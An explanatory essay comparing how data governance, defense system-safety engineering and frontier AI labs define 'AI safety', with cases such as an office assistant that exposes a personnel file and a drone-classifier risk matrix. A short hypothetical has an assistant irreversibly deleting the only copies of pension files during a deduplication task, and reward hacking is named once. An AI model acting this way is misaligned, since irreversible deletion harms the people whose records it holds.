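# What "AI safety" means in data governance, defense and frontier AI labs, and whether the differences cause coordination failures

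## The communities, the word and a test for coordination failure

People roughly agree that "AI safety" means work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. They disagree about which harms count, whether the term covers attacks by outsiders, and whether what must be safe is the model, the finished product or the whole organization around it. These disagreements mattered less when people with different views rarely met. Now one language model can process a government agency's records, be part of a military planning tool and be subject to its developer's rules about what customers may do with it.

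Three communities deal with systems like that. The data governance community consists of privacy officers, data stewards (who look after the quality and use of particular datasets), records managers, auditors and data protection regulators. They control how organizations collect, use, keep and share data. A privacy officer has to be able to show a regulator or a court that the organization had a lawful reason to hold a record and that no unauthorized person saw it. The people whom the records describe can usually complain and sometimes sue.

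The defense community includes the armed forces, their safety engineers and testers, the officials who buy equipment and the contractors who supply it. A safety engineer on a weapons program is accountable for whether the weapon harms its own crew or people it isn't meant to harm. The officials who accept the remaining risk are accountable to a chain of command that, in a democracy, ends with ministers and a legislature. Contractors are accountable to the buyer, mostly through the contract.

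Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers train and test the models, and their policy staff write the terms of use. Labs answer to boards, investors and customers. For most of their history they had no safety regulator, so they have largely decided for themselves what safety requires. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have begun to introduce safety regulation.

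Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, instead sorts users of the phrase "AI safety" into four communities by the question each asks: whether AI will kill us, whether it discriminates, how people misuse it and how they can hack it. A single lab may employ people from all four, and his table has no row for records managers or military safety engineers. To study coordination, it is more useful to sort people by what they are responsible for and whom they answer to. A privacy officer and a weapons tester may worry about the same fault in the same model but have to satisfy different people with different paperwork.

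### Tolerable risk

Engineers had a definition of safety long before anyone worried about language models. The standard one is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for committees that write technical standards. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

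A procedure follows from the definitions. Someone works out who will use the product, what they will use it for, and how they will predictably misuse it. They then list the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal and estimate the risk from each. Where the risk is too high, the designers reduce it and estimate again. They change the design first, then add guards, and use warnings last, because guards fail and people ignore warnings.

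This scheme defines safety for a product in a particular use, so a general-purpose model with no stated use has no defined level of safety. It also leaves open who decides what society will tolerate. In practice, a regulator, a military official or a company board decides, and they may set quite different limits under the same definition. The list of harms is also short. A leaked medical file, or a bank's refusal to lend on racial grounds, does not obviously injure anyone's health or damage property.

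ISO/IEC also advise drafters to replace the words "safe" and "safety" with the specific objective wherever they can, such as "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" or "slip resistant" for a "safe" floor covering. Readers tend to take "safe" and "safety" as a promise that there is no risk.

Not all engineers accept tolerable risk as the goal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, sets the stricter goal of avoiding losses in every state that the system's analysts foresaw, however improbable those losses are. A known one-in-a-million fault could count as a tolerable risk but would not meet this stricter goal. Under both views, safety depends on the context of use.

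*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, while others use it to mean alignment, which is making a system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. The paper considers this confusion serious because researchers are borrowing methods from safety engineering that rely on a distinction between meeting requirements and being safe. For example, a crop-spraying drone that does exactly what its owner wants over a school playground is aligned but unsafe.

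### Accidents and attackers

The usual line between safety and security depends on whether anyone meant the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the channel may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch reveals the damage. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to fit her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

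*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) uses a distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security concerns the harm the surroundings do to the system. This mostly agrees with a distinction based on intent, but the two differ over misuse. If a user politely asks a chatbot for help making a poison and gets it without tricking the system, the user's intent to harm points to security, but the harm passes from the system to its surroundings, which points to safety. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, although they would prefer not to. The classification matters in practice because much of frontier labs' safety policies deals with this kind of misuse.

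Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao uses a hypothetical automated car to show how the shared word might hide a danger. The car comes with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument includes a mitigation for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. An attacker who bypasses the signature check on software updates could install one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, and the argument would no longer hold. If the review papers call both kinds of problem *anquan*, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never request an analysis of possible attacks. Zhao points to no real review that went wrong this way. The mechanism is still plausible, but it is hard to study because there is little record of questions that nobody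 asked.

### How the phrase spread

The phrase "AI safety" has different origins from Guide 51. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) from machines at least as capable as people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) goes back further, to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that machines might come to dominate their makers. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set out a technical agenda of five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), maintaining oversight as systems improve, exploring safely, and staying robust when conditions differ from those in training. This agenda addressed less extreme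 risks than the earlier writing did, since even a household robot could run into all five problems.

Other researchers were meanwhile studying algorithmic bias and surveillance. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, that until recently they had seen themselves as working in entirely separate fields. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "AI safety" came to cover nearly every concern about AI. The new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

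Yudkowsky objected, telling Semafor that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AIs to lend fairly are different projects and need different names, because it is better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, said more mildly that someone worried about deepfakes should use that word.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said that academic researchers, and then trust and safety teams at technology companies, first defined the subject broadly, and that the British AI Safety Institute then tried to narrow it. Both accounts seem partly right. Work on harm from ordinary algorithms is old, but the people who did it seldom called it AI safety, and for most of a decade the phrase was used mainly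 by the smaller group.

Both scopes have since appeared in official texts. Wang compares the *Blueprint*, which covers discrimination and careless use of data, with SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill about models that might cause mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text without satisfying the other.

### Why a vague word can help

People can still work together without agreeing on a definition. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Star and Griesemer studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum, wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. They all worked with the same animals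 and terrain without settling what these were for. "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation", Star and Griesemer concluded. They called such shared things boundary objects, which are loosely defined in common use, precisely defined in each group's own work, and recognizable to everyone.

The other half of their explanation, which gets less attention, is that Grinnell laid down strict methods for collecting and labeling. Trappers could catch a bobcat for any reason, but the skull had to arrive whole and correctly labeled. Alexander complained in a letter that trappers kept hitting the animals on the head. Star returned to the point in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, objecting that most people who use the idea focus on its flexibility and neglect the arrangements for information and work that go with it.

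Wang argues that AI safety is a boundary object, a term loose enough for groups with little else in common to each find their own concern in it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, lost jobs, biosecurity and foreign actors' training of models under one heading. That looseness can also hide a choice. Wang sees American export controls on advanced chips as mostly about competition with China, and treating them as AI safety obscures the possibility that the rivalry itself raises the danger.

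On Star's fuller account, coordination depends on what groups exchange, such as the label on a specimen. Two bodies can mean different things by "safety" as long as the test results, incident reports or contract clauses that pass between them are exact enough for both to use. Trouble is most likely when someone writes the word "safety" into one of these without defining it.

People in the field appear to see inconsistent terminology as a real problem but not a top priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Its list of areas worth work included harmonizing terminology, but participants did not score this among the ten most important. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second.

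### What people say and what they do

A group's definition can be a poor guide to its behavior. Haslanger's *What Are We Talking About?* (2005) distinguishes the manifest concept, which is explicit and public, from the operative concept, which people follow in practice. In her example, a school district's rule said that pupils were tardy if they reached homeroom after the 8:25 bell. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher handed in the attendance sheet only after the first period, so nobody was ever counted as tardy that day.

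*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses the distinction between stated and practiced meaning to argue that AI safety researchers often practice a narrower concept than the one they profess. The distinction applies equally well to a privacy office or a weapons program. An organization states its meaning in glossaries and policies, but what it means in practice shows in what it tests, what it funds, what it reports as an incident and what would make it stop a release. Two agencies can therefore misunderstand each other even if their glossaries are identical, and agencies with conflicting glossaries may run the same tests without noticing.

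### The test

A coordination failure is a cost that arises because bodies acted on different meanings and that a shared meaning would have prevented. Four questions pick it out:

1. Did two bodies have to act on the same system or rule?
2. Did they act on different meanings of safety?
3. Did a cost follow?
4. Would a shared meaning have removed it?

A case counts as a coordination failure only if all four answers are yes. The first question rules out differences between groups whose work never overlaps. A bank's fairness auditor and a missile tester, for example, can disagree about the word without harming anyone. On the second, what the groups do matters more than how their glossaries define the word. The third requires a specific consequence, such as a hazard that nobody tested for, a delay or an injury, and someone who bore it. Confusion alone does not qualify. The fourth is the hardest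 to answer because it concerns something that did not happen.

A hypothetical hospital buys a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The vendor certifies it as "safety tested", meaning that it refuses to give out dangerous instructions. The hospital's safety board assumes that someone has measured how often the program misses a heart attack, so it skips its own check. Nobody has measured this, and patients who should have been seen immediately are left waiting. If the board and the vendor had meant the same thing by "safety tested", the board would have run the check.

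The same harm can have other causes even when both sides define safety the same way. If both define it by the rate of missed heart attacks, but the vendor pushes for a lenient limit because a strict one would delay the sale, the cause is a conflict of interest, and a better definition would only make that conflict more obvious. If they also agree on the limit, but each claims the sole right to decide when to switch the program off and it keeps running while they argue, the cause is a dispute over authority. If they agree on the measure, the limit and who decides, but nobody does the monthly review of errors that the contract requires, the cause is neglect.

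Real cases mix these, and some people may like the ambiguity. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he guessed that campaigners on AI bias were broadening the word to kill off work on preventing extinction. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion "purposeful" and thought it served people with an interest in diversity programs. Neither offered much evidence. But where such a charge is true, people are using the different meanings to advance their own side in a conflict of interest, and a glossary won't stop them.

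The best evidence on the fourth question is usually what happened once the parties understood each other. Differing meanings probably caused the dispute if the parties then settled, but probably not if they kept fighting. This evidence exists only when there was a dispute. Where the failure is a question that nobody asked, as with Zhao's car, the judgment has to rest on whether the missing check was routine in the other community and would have caught the fault.

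## What AI safety means in data governance

People who manage data seldom use the phrase "AI safety". They ask whether the organization may use the data, whether the data is good enough, who can see it, and whether anyone could later work out what happened. They may turn down an AI system that fails these checks even if it has never given a dangerous answer. Few of their documents define safety, so an outsider has to infer a definition from the checks.

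### The checks

Suppose an insurer wants to use ten years of customers' letters to build an assistant for its claims staff. The privacy officer first asks for a lawful basis, the legal ground that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for using personal data. It could be the customer's consent, a contract or a legal duty. The GDPR also generally limits new uses to purposes compatible with the original one. The customers wrote to get their claims paid, so an assistant that helps staff pay later claims is probably compatible, but a model that predicts which customers will sue probably is not.

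A data steward then looks at quality. If a scanner misread the amounts in old letters, the assistant will repeat the wrong amounts. The steward also wants provenance, a record of where each letter came from and what people and programs have done to it since, so that someone can trace a wrong answer to its cause. The records manager brings up retention. If the insurer has promised to delete letters after seven years, it also has to delete the copies in the assistant's search index, which are easy to forget. Text already used to train a model is even harder to remove.

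Access control determines which employees can retrieve which letters. Leakage occurs when information gets out despite those controls, for instance when a model repeats a passage from its training data to a stranger. Finally, an auditor wants a log that shows who asked the assistant what, which letters it drew on and what it answered. If the insurer can't produce the log, the auditor may fail the system even if nothing has gone wrong.

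Regulators care about the first and last stages of this process as much as the organizations do. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish regulator. The board said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in the training data, or extract their data by querying it. The board also said that unlawful training can affect whether it is lawful to use the model later, unless the developer has properly anonymized it. Regulators could therefore reach different verdicts on two models that give identical answers in every test, because only one developer obtained its data lawfully.

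Supervisors outside data protection ask for many of the same things. OCC (2026), a framework that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote for bank examiners, has 16 components, none of which has "safety" in its name. They include a defined purpose and permitted use, data governance, privacy, cybersecurity, testing, and documentation that an auditor can follow.

### Which standards define safety

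ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, not for how any model behaves. The organization first writes down criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses how each risk could affect the organization, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with the criteria. It then chooses controls, checks them for omissions against a reference list in an annex, and justifies in writing what it includes and leaves out. Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. A separate impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

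ISO/IEC 42001 defines 26 terms of its own, including "information security" and "data quality" but not "safety", and takes further terms from a companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Its introduction lists safety as a concern alongside security, fairness, transparency and data quality. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. This is much wider than the definition in Guide 51, which covers only harm. A note allows organizations to use Guide 51's definition if it suits their sector, and lets each adopt a view of risk that fits its own context.

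This freedom matters to anyone who buys from a certified company. A maker of surgical robots and an advertising firm could both conform to the standard, the first with limits on injuries to patients and the second with limits on complaints from clients. The certificate shows that a company has set limits and has a process for checking itself against them, but not what the limits are. A hospital that took the certificate as proof of a safe product would repeat the mistake it made with the "safety tested" program for sorting patients.

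The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the data itself. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of data quality from part 1, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Data has quality if it meets "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". A list of addresses that is a year out of date might be good enough for a marketing model but not for dispatching ambulances. ISO's part 3 (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but doesn't prescribe a detailed process, methods or metrics, and ISO's part 5 (2025) helps boards and other governing bodies oversee the work. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the series also gives data scientists, engineers and business leaders consistent definitions.

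Shared definitions of data quality are useful, especially now that Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for data quality in high-risk systems. But these standards cover only the data, so an organization could meet all of them and still use the data in an unsafe system.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "safe". One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists it as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Used under defined conditions, a safe system doesn't endanger people's lives or health, property or the environment. NIST took this definition from an ISO/IEC technical specification, and it is close to Guide 51's list of harms. The recommended practices also come from traditional safety engineering: simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system,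 monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down. NIST advises AI developers to learn from transportation and healthcare.

NIST lists "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" separately from safety. A secure system maintains "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by keeping out unauthorized people. For privacy, NIST refers to practices that "safeguard human autonomy, identity, and dignity". A program that reveals an employee's medical history to a colleague fails on both counts but could still be safe in NIST's sense. If the same program reveals the home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, it endangers a life and fails on safety as well. A single disclosure can therefore fall under several categories, and NIST recognizes that the characteristics influence each other.

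AI Alliance, a guide from an association of technology companies and research institutions, describes this as "safe" in "the narrow sense". NIST itself sometimes uses the term more broadly. In one item of its mapping of its framework onto ISO/IEC 42001, NIST asks for policies that foster a "safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI, which a privacy officer could reasonably read as covering privacy too.

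NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is under revision, so its wording may change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect the entry on fairness, but it doesn't cover the definitions of safe, secure or private. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a concept note that NIST released in April 2026 for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. Safety and security may be hardest to separate there, because an intruder who alters a sensor reading at a water plant could poison people.

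### What the trade press calls it

Six recent articles on how to control AI give a rough idea of how people in the field talk. Three come from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, two from Dataversity, which publishes and runs conferences on data management, and one from the magazine *Database Trends and Applications* (DBTA). The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the three articles sampled in full or in the opening pages of the other three. It would have been relevant in all six, but six articles are too few to estimate how often the whole profession uses it.

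The usual term in data governance is "AI governance", often used alongside "trust" or "responsible". In DBTA's *Reimagining Data Governance and Security in the Era of AI*, Scott Gnau of the software company InterSystems says that provenance "enables trust in applications", and other contributors blame poor access controls and missing records of where data has been. Dataversity's *DGIQ + AIGov Conference*, a review of a 2024 event, separates data risks, such as errors and breaches, from AI risks, such as bias and opacity, and has no category called safety.

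The word "safety" does appear without "AI" in front of it. Dataversity's *Data Governance and AI Governance* says that AI governance should keep tools "safe and ethical", and that more intelligent systems pose greater risks to human safety and well-being. It describes this concern as a perspective "not present in" data governance, and so treats physical safety as outside the field, or at least as new to it.

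Sales material can make bolder claims, as when Infosys BPM's *when data governance becomes the real AI safety net* calls data governance "central to AI safety". The outsourcing company lists as dangers gaps in data quality, biased labels, re-identification of people from supposedly anonymous records, and models that drift as conditions change. These are mostly familiar data governance concerns relabeled as AI safety, and Infosys BPM sells services to deal with them. The page shows that a customer could buy "AI safety" and receive a data audit, though one vendor's page can't show how common this usage is.

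Security specialists draw the boundary differently again. In a 2024 article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Ken Huang puts data privacy under AI security as part of confidentiality. Huang reserves AI safety for broader questions of human well-being, ethics and social values, and considers the vocabulary of AI security fairly settled but says AI safety still lacks common definitions.

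An executive order of September 29, 2026 told American federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in most official documents. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, a legal analysis for the IAPP, the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI for now, so the new term covers the same systems. Laws, contracts and company policies still use "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) uses both terms. NIST updated it under the new title the day after the order, but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

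When two terms mean the same thing, a cross-reference usually clears up the confusion, so they cause less trouble than a single term with several meanings. But the order asked for proposed legislative language on a federal definition within 60 days, so the two terms could still come to mean different things. Dickey advises governance staff to manage both vocabularies without assuming that they match in every legal setting.

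### Old gaps

Joseph Wallace, who directs data and AI governance at Adobe, argues in *AI governance*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, that AI has made an old problem harder to ignore. He spent close to a decade begging colleagues to describe and label their data properly. He recalls an engineer with an urgent job and a crying child who, late one Friday night, typed "asdf" as a dataset's label. Organizations could get by with some of this before AI, but Wallace writes that AI "amplifies" such "governance debt."

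Wallace's remedy, which has little to do with definitions, was to stop sending out policy documents and start attending the meetings where engineers and product managers made their decisions. He presented the same governance requirement to engineers as reliability, to product managers as a way to avoid having a launch pulled back, and to executives as insurance. This approach works much like the labeling rules at Star and Griesemer's museum. His only evidence is his own experience within one company, which could impose the requirement if persuasion failed, an option that separate organizations don't usually have.

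Not everyone in data governance agrees that the problem is old. Steven Tiell, who heads AI governance advice at the software company SAS, told DBTA that traditional approaches are "insufficient to manage the risks posed by AI systems". He said banks have used statistical models for decades and know how they go wrong, whereas the risks of newer models are less well known and far more people are exposed to them. Both views can be right, because Wallace's argument is strongest for faults in the data and its access rules, while Tiell's is strongest for faults in the model.

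### A personnel file in the wrong hands

In *Foundational considerations in mitigating AI data risk*, Bryant and Resmerita use a hypothetical case to warn that an AI assistant may show confidential data to the wrong people if a company lacks classification labels and detailed access controls.

1. A human resources manager writes Dana a warning letter about her absences, which mentions her medical treatment. The manager saves it in a folder that every employee can open because of an old setting. Nobody labels the letter confidential.
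2. The company installs an office assistant. The software copies the text of every file into a search index, together with a record of which accounts may open each file.
3. Tom, who works in sales, asks the assistant why Dana missed the spring trade fair.
4. The assistant looks for passages that match the question and discards any that Tom's account can't open. The letter stays in, because the old setting gives Tom access.
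5. A language model receives the question and the remaining passages. It writes an accurate summary of Dana's treatment and her warning, with a link to the letter.

Every part of the system worked as its designers intended. The search found the most relevant document, the filter applied the permissions it had, and the model summarized the text accurately. A test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests would not have caught the problem, because Tom's question is innocent and the same answer might have been proper if Dana's human resources manager had asked. The model cannot determine from the question or the letter who is entitled to the answer.

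To a privacy officer, this is still a central failure. The company could lawfully hold the letter to manage Dana's employment, but not to satisfy Tom's curiosity. Under the GDPR, a security failure that leads to unauthorized disclosure is a personal data breach even when it is accidental, and Dana can complain to a regulator. It doesn't help that the answer was correct, because an invented answer would have caused a different problem but would not have disclosed her medical treatment.

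The case also doesn't fit the usual distinction between safety and security. Tom meant no harm, but a data governance team would record the accident as a security failure because ISO/IEC 42001 defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with no mention of an attacker. An engineer who sorts incidents by intent might record it as a safety failure. Someone who used NIST's definition of "safe" would probably not classify it as a safety issue.

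The letter had been open to everyone for years before the assistant arrived, but to find it Tom would have needed to know that it existed and which folder to look in. Permissions should have protected the letter. Instead, it was protected only by being hard to find, and the assistant made it easy to find. This is the kind of amplification Wallace has in mind.

Retraining the model would not help much. It would still lack the information to tell Tom from a manager, and if it refused all questions about personnel matters, it would be useless to the human resources staff. The company has to correct the folder's permissions, make sure the index reflects the change, look for other folders with the same setting, and read the log to see who else received the letter. Without a log, the company can't tell Dana who saw her file, and it will struggle to decide whether the law requires it to notify anyone.

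Correct permissions are not always enough either. Some assistants could search using their own account, which can open everything, without checking the rights of the person who asks. The letter could then reach Tom even if the folder settings were perfect. The privacy officer therefore has to ask both whose permissions the assistant uses and whether those permissions are right.

### Harm from well-governed data

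Good data governance does not stop a model from doing harm with data it is allowed to use. Suppose the company fixes its permissions and authorizes the assistant to edit personnel records. A manager asks it to remove duplicates, and it deletes the only copies of several pension files. The company had a lawful basis for using the data, the data was accurate, the permissions were correct and the log is complete. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison from published chemistry could pass the same checks.

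Incident responders already count such cases. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents, along with cyberattacks on AI systems. Good access records would help investigators reconstruct many of these events but would not necessarily have prevented them.

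In reply, the community partly agrees and divides the work. The conference review from Dataversity recommends that organizations align their data, AI and risk frameworks. The other Dataversity article gives the example of a retailer whose recommendation engine suggests products that customers don't want. The data team finds missing attributes and inconsistent standards in the product records, while the AI team finds a fault in how the algorithm weighs customers' preferences. Either team alone might have fixed half the problem. The conference review also warns that merging the frameworks can make one set of needs overshadow the other, so a single combined checklist isn't obviously better than two teams that talk to each other.

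A stronger reply is that data controls limit the damage whatever the cause. Rick Vanover of the data protection company Veeam told DBTA that once an AI tool is part of a business process, the organization should protect and manage it like everything else. For the pension files, that would mean a backup, a limit on how many records one account can delete, and a second person's approval for permanent deletion. These measures would work whether the fault lay with a confused model, a hijacked one or a careless employee.

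This seems right for systems that work inside an organization, where much of the harm requires access to records or accounts that somebody controls. It is much weaker for harms that need no restricted data. Access rules can't stop a model from giving a user dangerous advice based on public information, and a privacy audit doesn't test for this, so someone else has to. A company's data team may assume that the model's developer has done so, while the developer assumes that the company has controlled what the model can reach. Participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, and clarifying these responsibilities is among the areas for future work.

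## What AI safety means in defense

American weapons programs use system safety, the engineering practice of finding the ways a particular system in a particular use could cause harm and reducing that risk to an accepted level. Under this practice, a written rule already requires an official of sufficient rank to accept the remaining risk on record before a system exposes people, equipment or the environment to a hazard its engineers have identified.

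Commanders and buyers also care whether the system will work when they order it to and whether an enemy or a supplier could interfere with it. They often call this security or reliability, but it also shapes what they mean by a safe system, and it can conflict with what a safety engineer wants.

### Accepting a risk

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), the main American text, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. It calls an event that unintentionally causes such harm a mishap. This includes a missile falling back on its launch crew, but not a missile destroying its target.

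No weapon is free of dangerous conditions, so engineers aim for acceptable risk. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, whereas under the military standard a risk is acceptable if the official with the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further mitigation.

Engineers list the hazards in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see, then rate the worst credible result of each one. A Catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could put three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser harm. Because the ratings count financial loss as well as injury, the loss of a drone worth $10 million can get the same rating as a death.

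The engineers also rate how likely the mishap is, from Frequent to Improbable, and read the level of risk from a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

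The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalog entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version as current. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still relied on it in a May 1, 2026 rule for one of its test centers. Under the rule, the center's commander must approve any High risk, and the safety offices above the center must be told of it within five working days.

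### A helicopter mistaken for a drone

Suppose an air base buys a gun to shoot down small drones. An AI classifier uses camera images to label each approaching object as a drone, a bird or a friendly aircraft, and a gunner decides whether to fire. One hazard is that the classifier labels a friendly helicopter as a drone and the gunner believes the label.

1. The helicopter's crew could die, so the severity is Catastrophic.
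2. About 1,000 friendly aircraft will pass the gun during its service life. The classifier mislabels one in 10,000 of them as a drone, and the gunner misses one such error in 20. The chance of a shootdown over the gun's life is then 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20, or one in 200. On the standard's example scale this is Occasional.
3. Catastrophic and Occasional together give a High risk.
4. The engineers look for ways to reduce it, starting with the most effective. Keeping the gun away from helicopter routes would eliminate the hazard, but the base needs it near the runway. A better camera would be a change to the design. The engineers choose the next kind of remedy, a protective device, which blocks firing whenever the target answers a coded radio query. It fails one time in 100, so the chance of a shootdown falls to one in 20,000.
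5. This is Remote, and the risk is now Serious. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, can accept a Serious risk, while a High one goes to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the people who will use the gun has to agree in both cases.

The order of remedies is much like Guide 51's, but programs should also avoid relying only on signs, procedures and training against a Catastrophic or Critical hazard.

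To lower this risk to Medium, the engineers would have to reduce the probability another fiftyfold, to below one in a million. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary. According to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a committee chose the probability numbers for an earlier edition and took one in a million from munitions work, where it had seemed "unapproachable".

The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. A gunner who sees the word "drone" on a screen may be less likely to recognize a helicopter than one who sees no label. Battle damage could both silence a helicopter's radio and make the helicopter fly in a way that confuses the classifier.

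The most doubtful number is the classifier's error rate. The standard requires engineers to assess software by the severity of the hazard and the amount of control the software has, rather than by severity and probability alone, because the failure rate of a software function is hard to determine and can't be estimated from historical data. If the gun fired by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene, the software would fall into the highest of five control categories. For a Catastrophic hazard, the program would then have to analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. With a gunner and a reliable blocking device, the category would probably be lower and the program could leave out the code analysis. A program manager who skips required work has to record the gap as a risk, which would be High for the gun that fires by itself, and then either pay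 for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

A trained classifier fits this scheme awkwardly. Reading its code reveals little, because its behavior depends mostly on numbers learned in training. Testers can measure its error rate, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Fog, a new paint scheme or a load hanging under the helicopter could change the error rate.

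The Department of Defense says on its system safety page that it is "imperative" to develop the discipline further for AI and autonomy, but progress on the standard has been slow. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024), two of the department's safety officials, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard. The working group in charge had not yet decided whether to recommend revising it, canceling it or adopting a nongovernment standard.

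### Civilians and autonomous weapons

The 2023 amendment made civilian harm an explicit part of system safety. DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that programs have to write requirements for reducing civilian harm into their specifications and pass them on to subcontractors. Civilian harm is defined to include civilian casualties and damage to property that isn't a military objective. Where practicable, programs also consider the loss of services civilians depend on, such as clean water and electricity.

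The new definition covers more than mishaps. If a commander orders a lawful strike and foresees that it will kill civilians, those deaths count as civilian harm even though they are not an equipment accident. A targeting aid that undercounts the people in a building could therefore be a safety problem even when the missile lands where the operator aimed it.

Weapons that select their own targets face additional rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that its operators set. If it can't, it must stop or ask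 for further instructions.

Senior officials review many of these weapons twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a covered weapon before formal development. The first two must approve it again before fielding, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

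These requirements may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover all the software involved, from finding a target to striking it. Otherwise, an AI system that nominates targets could matter more than the missile but get less scrutiny. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest update of the existing definitions.

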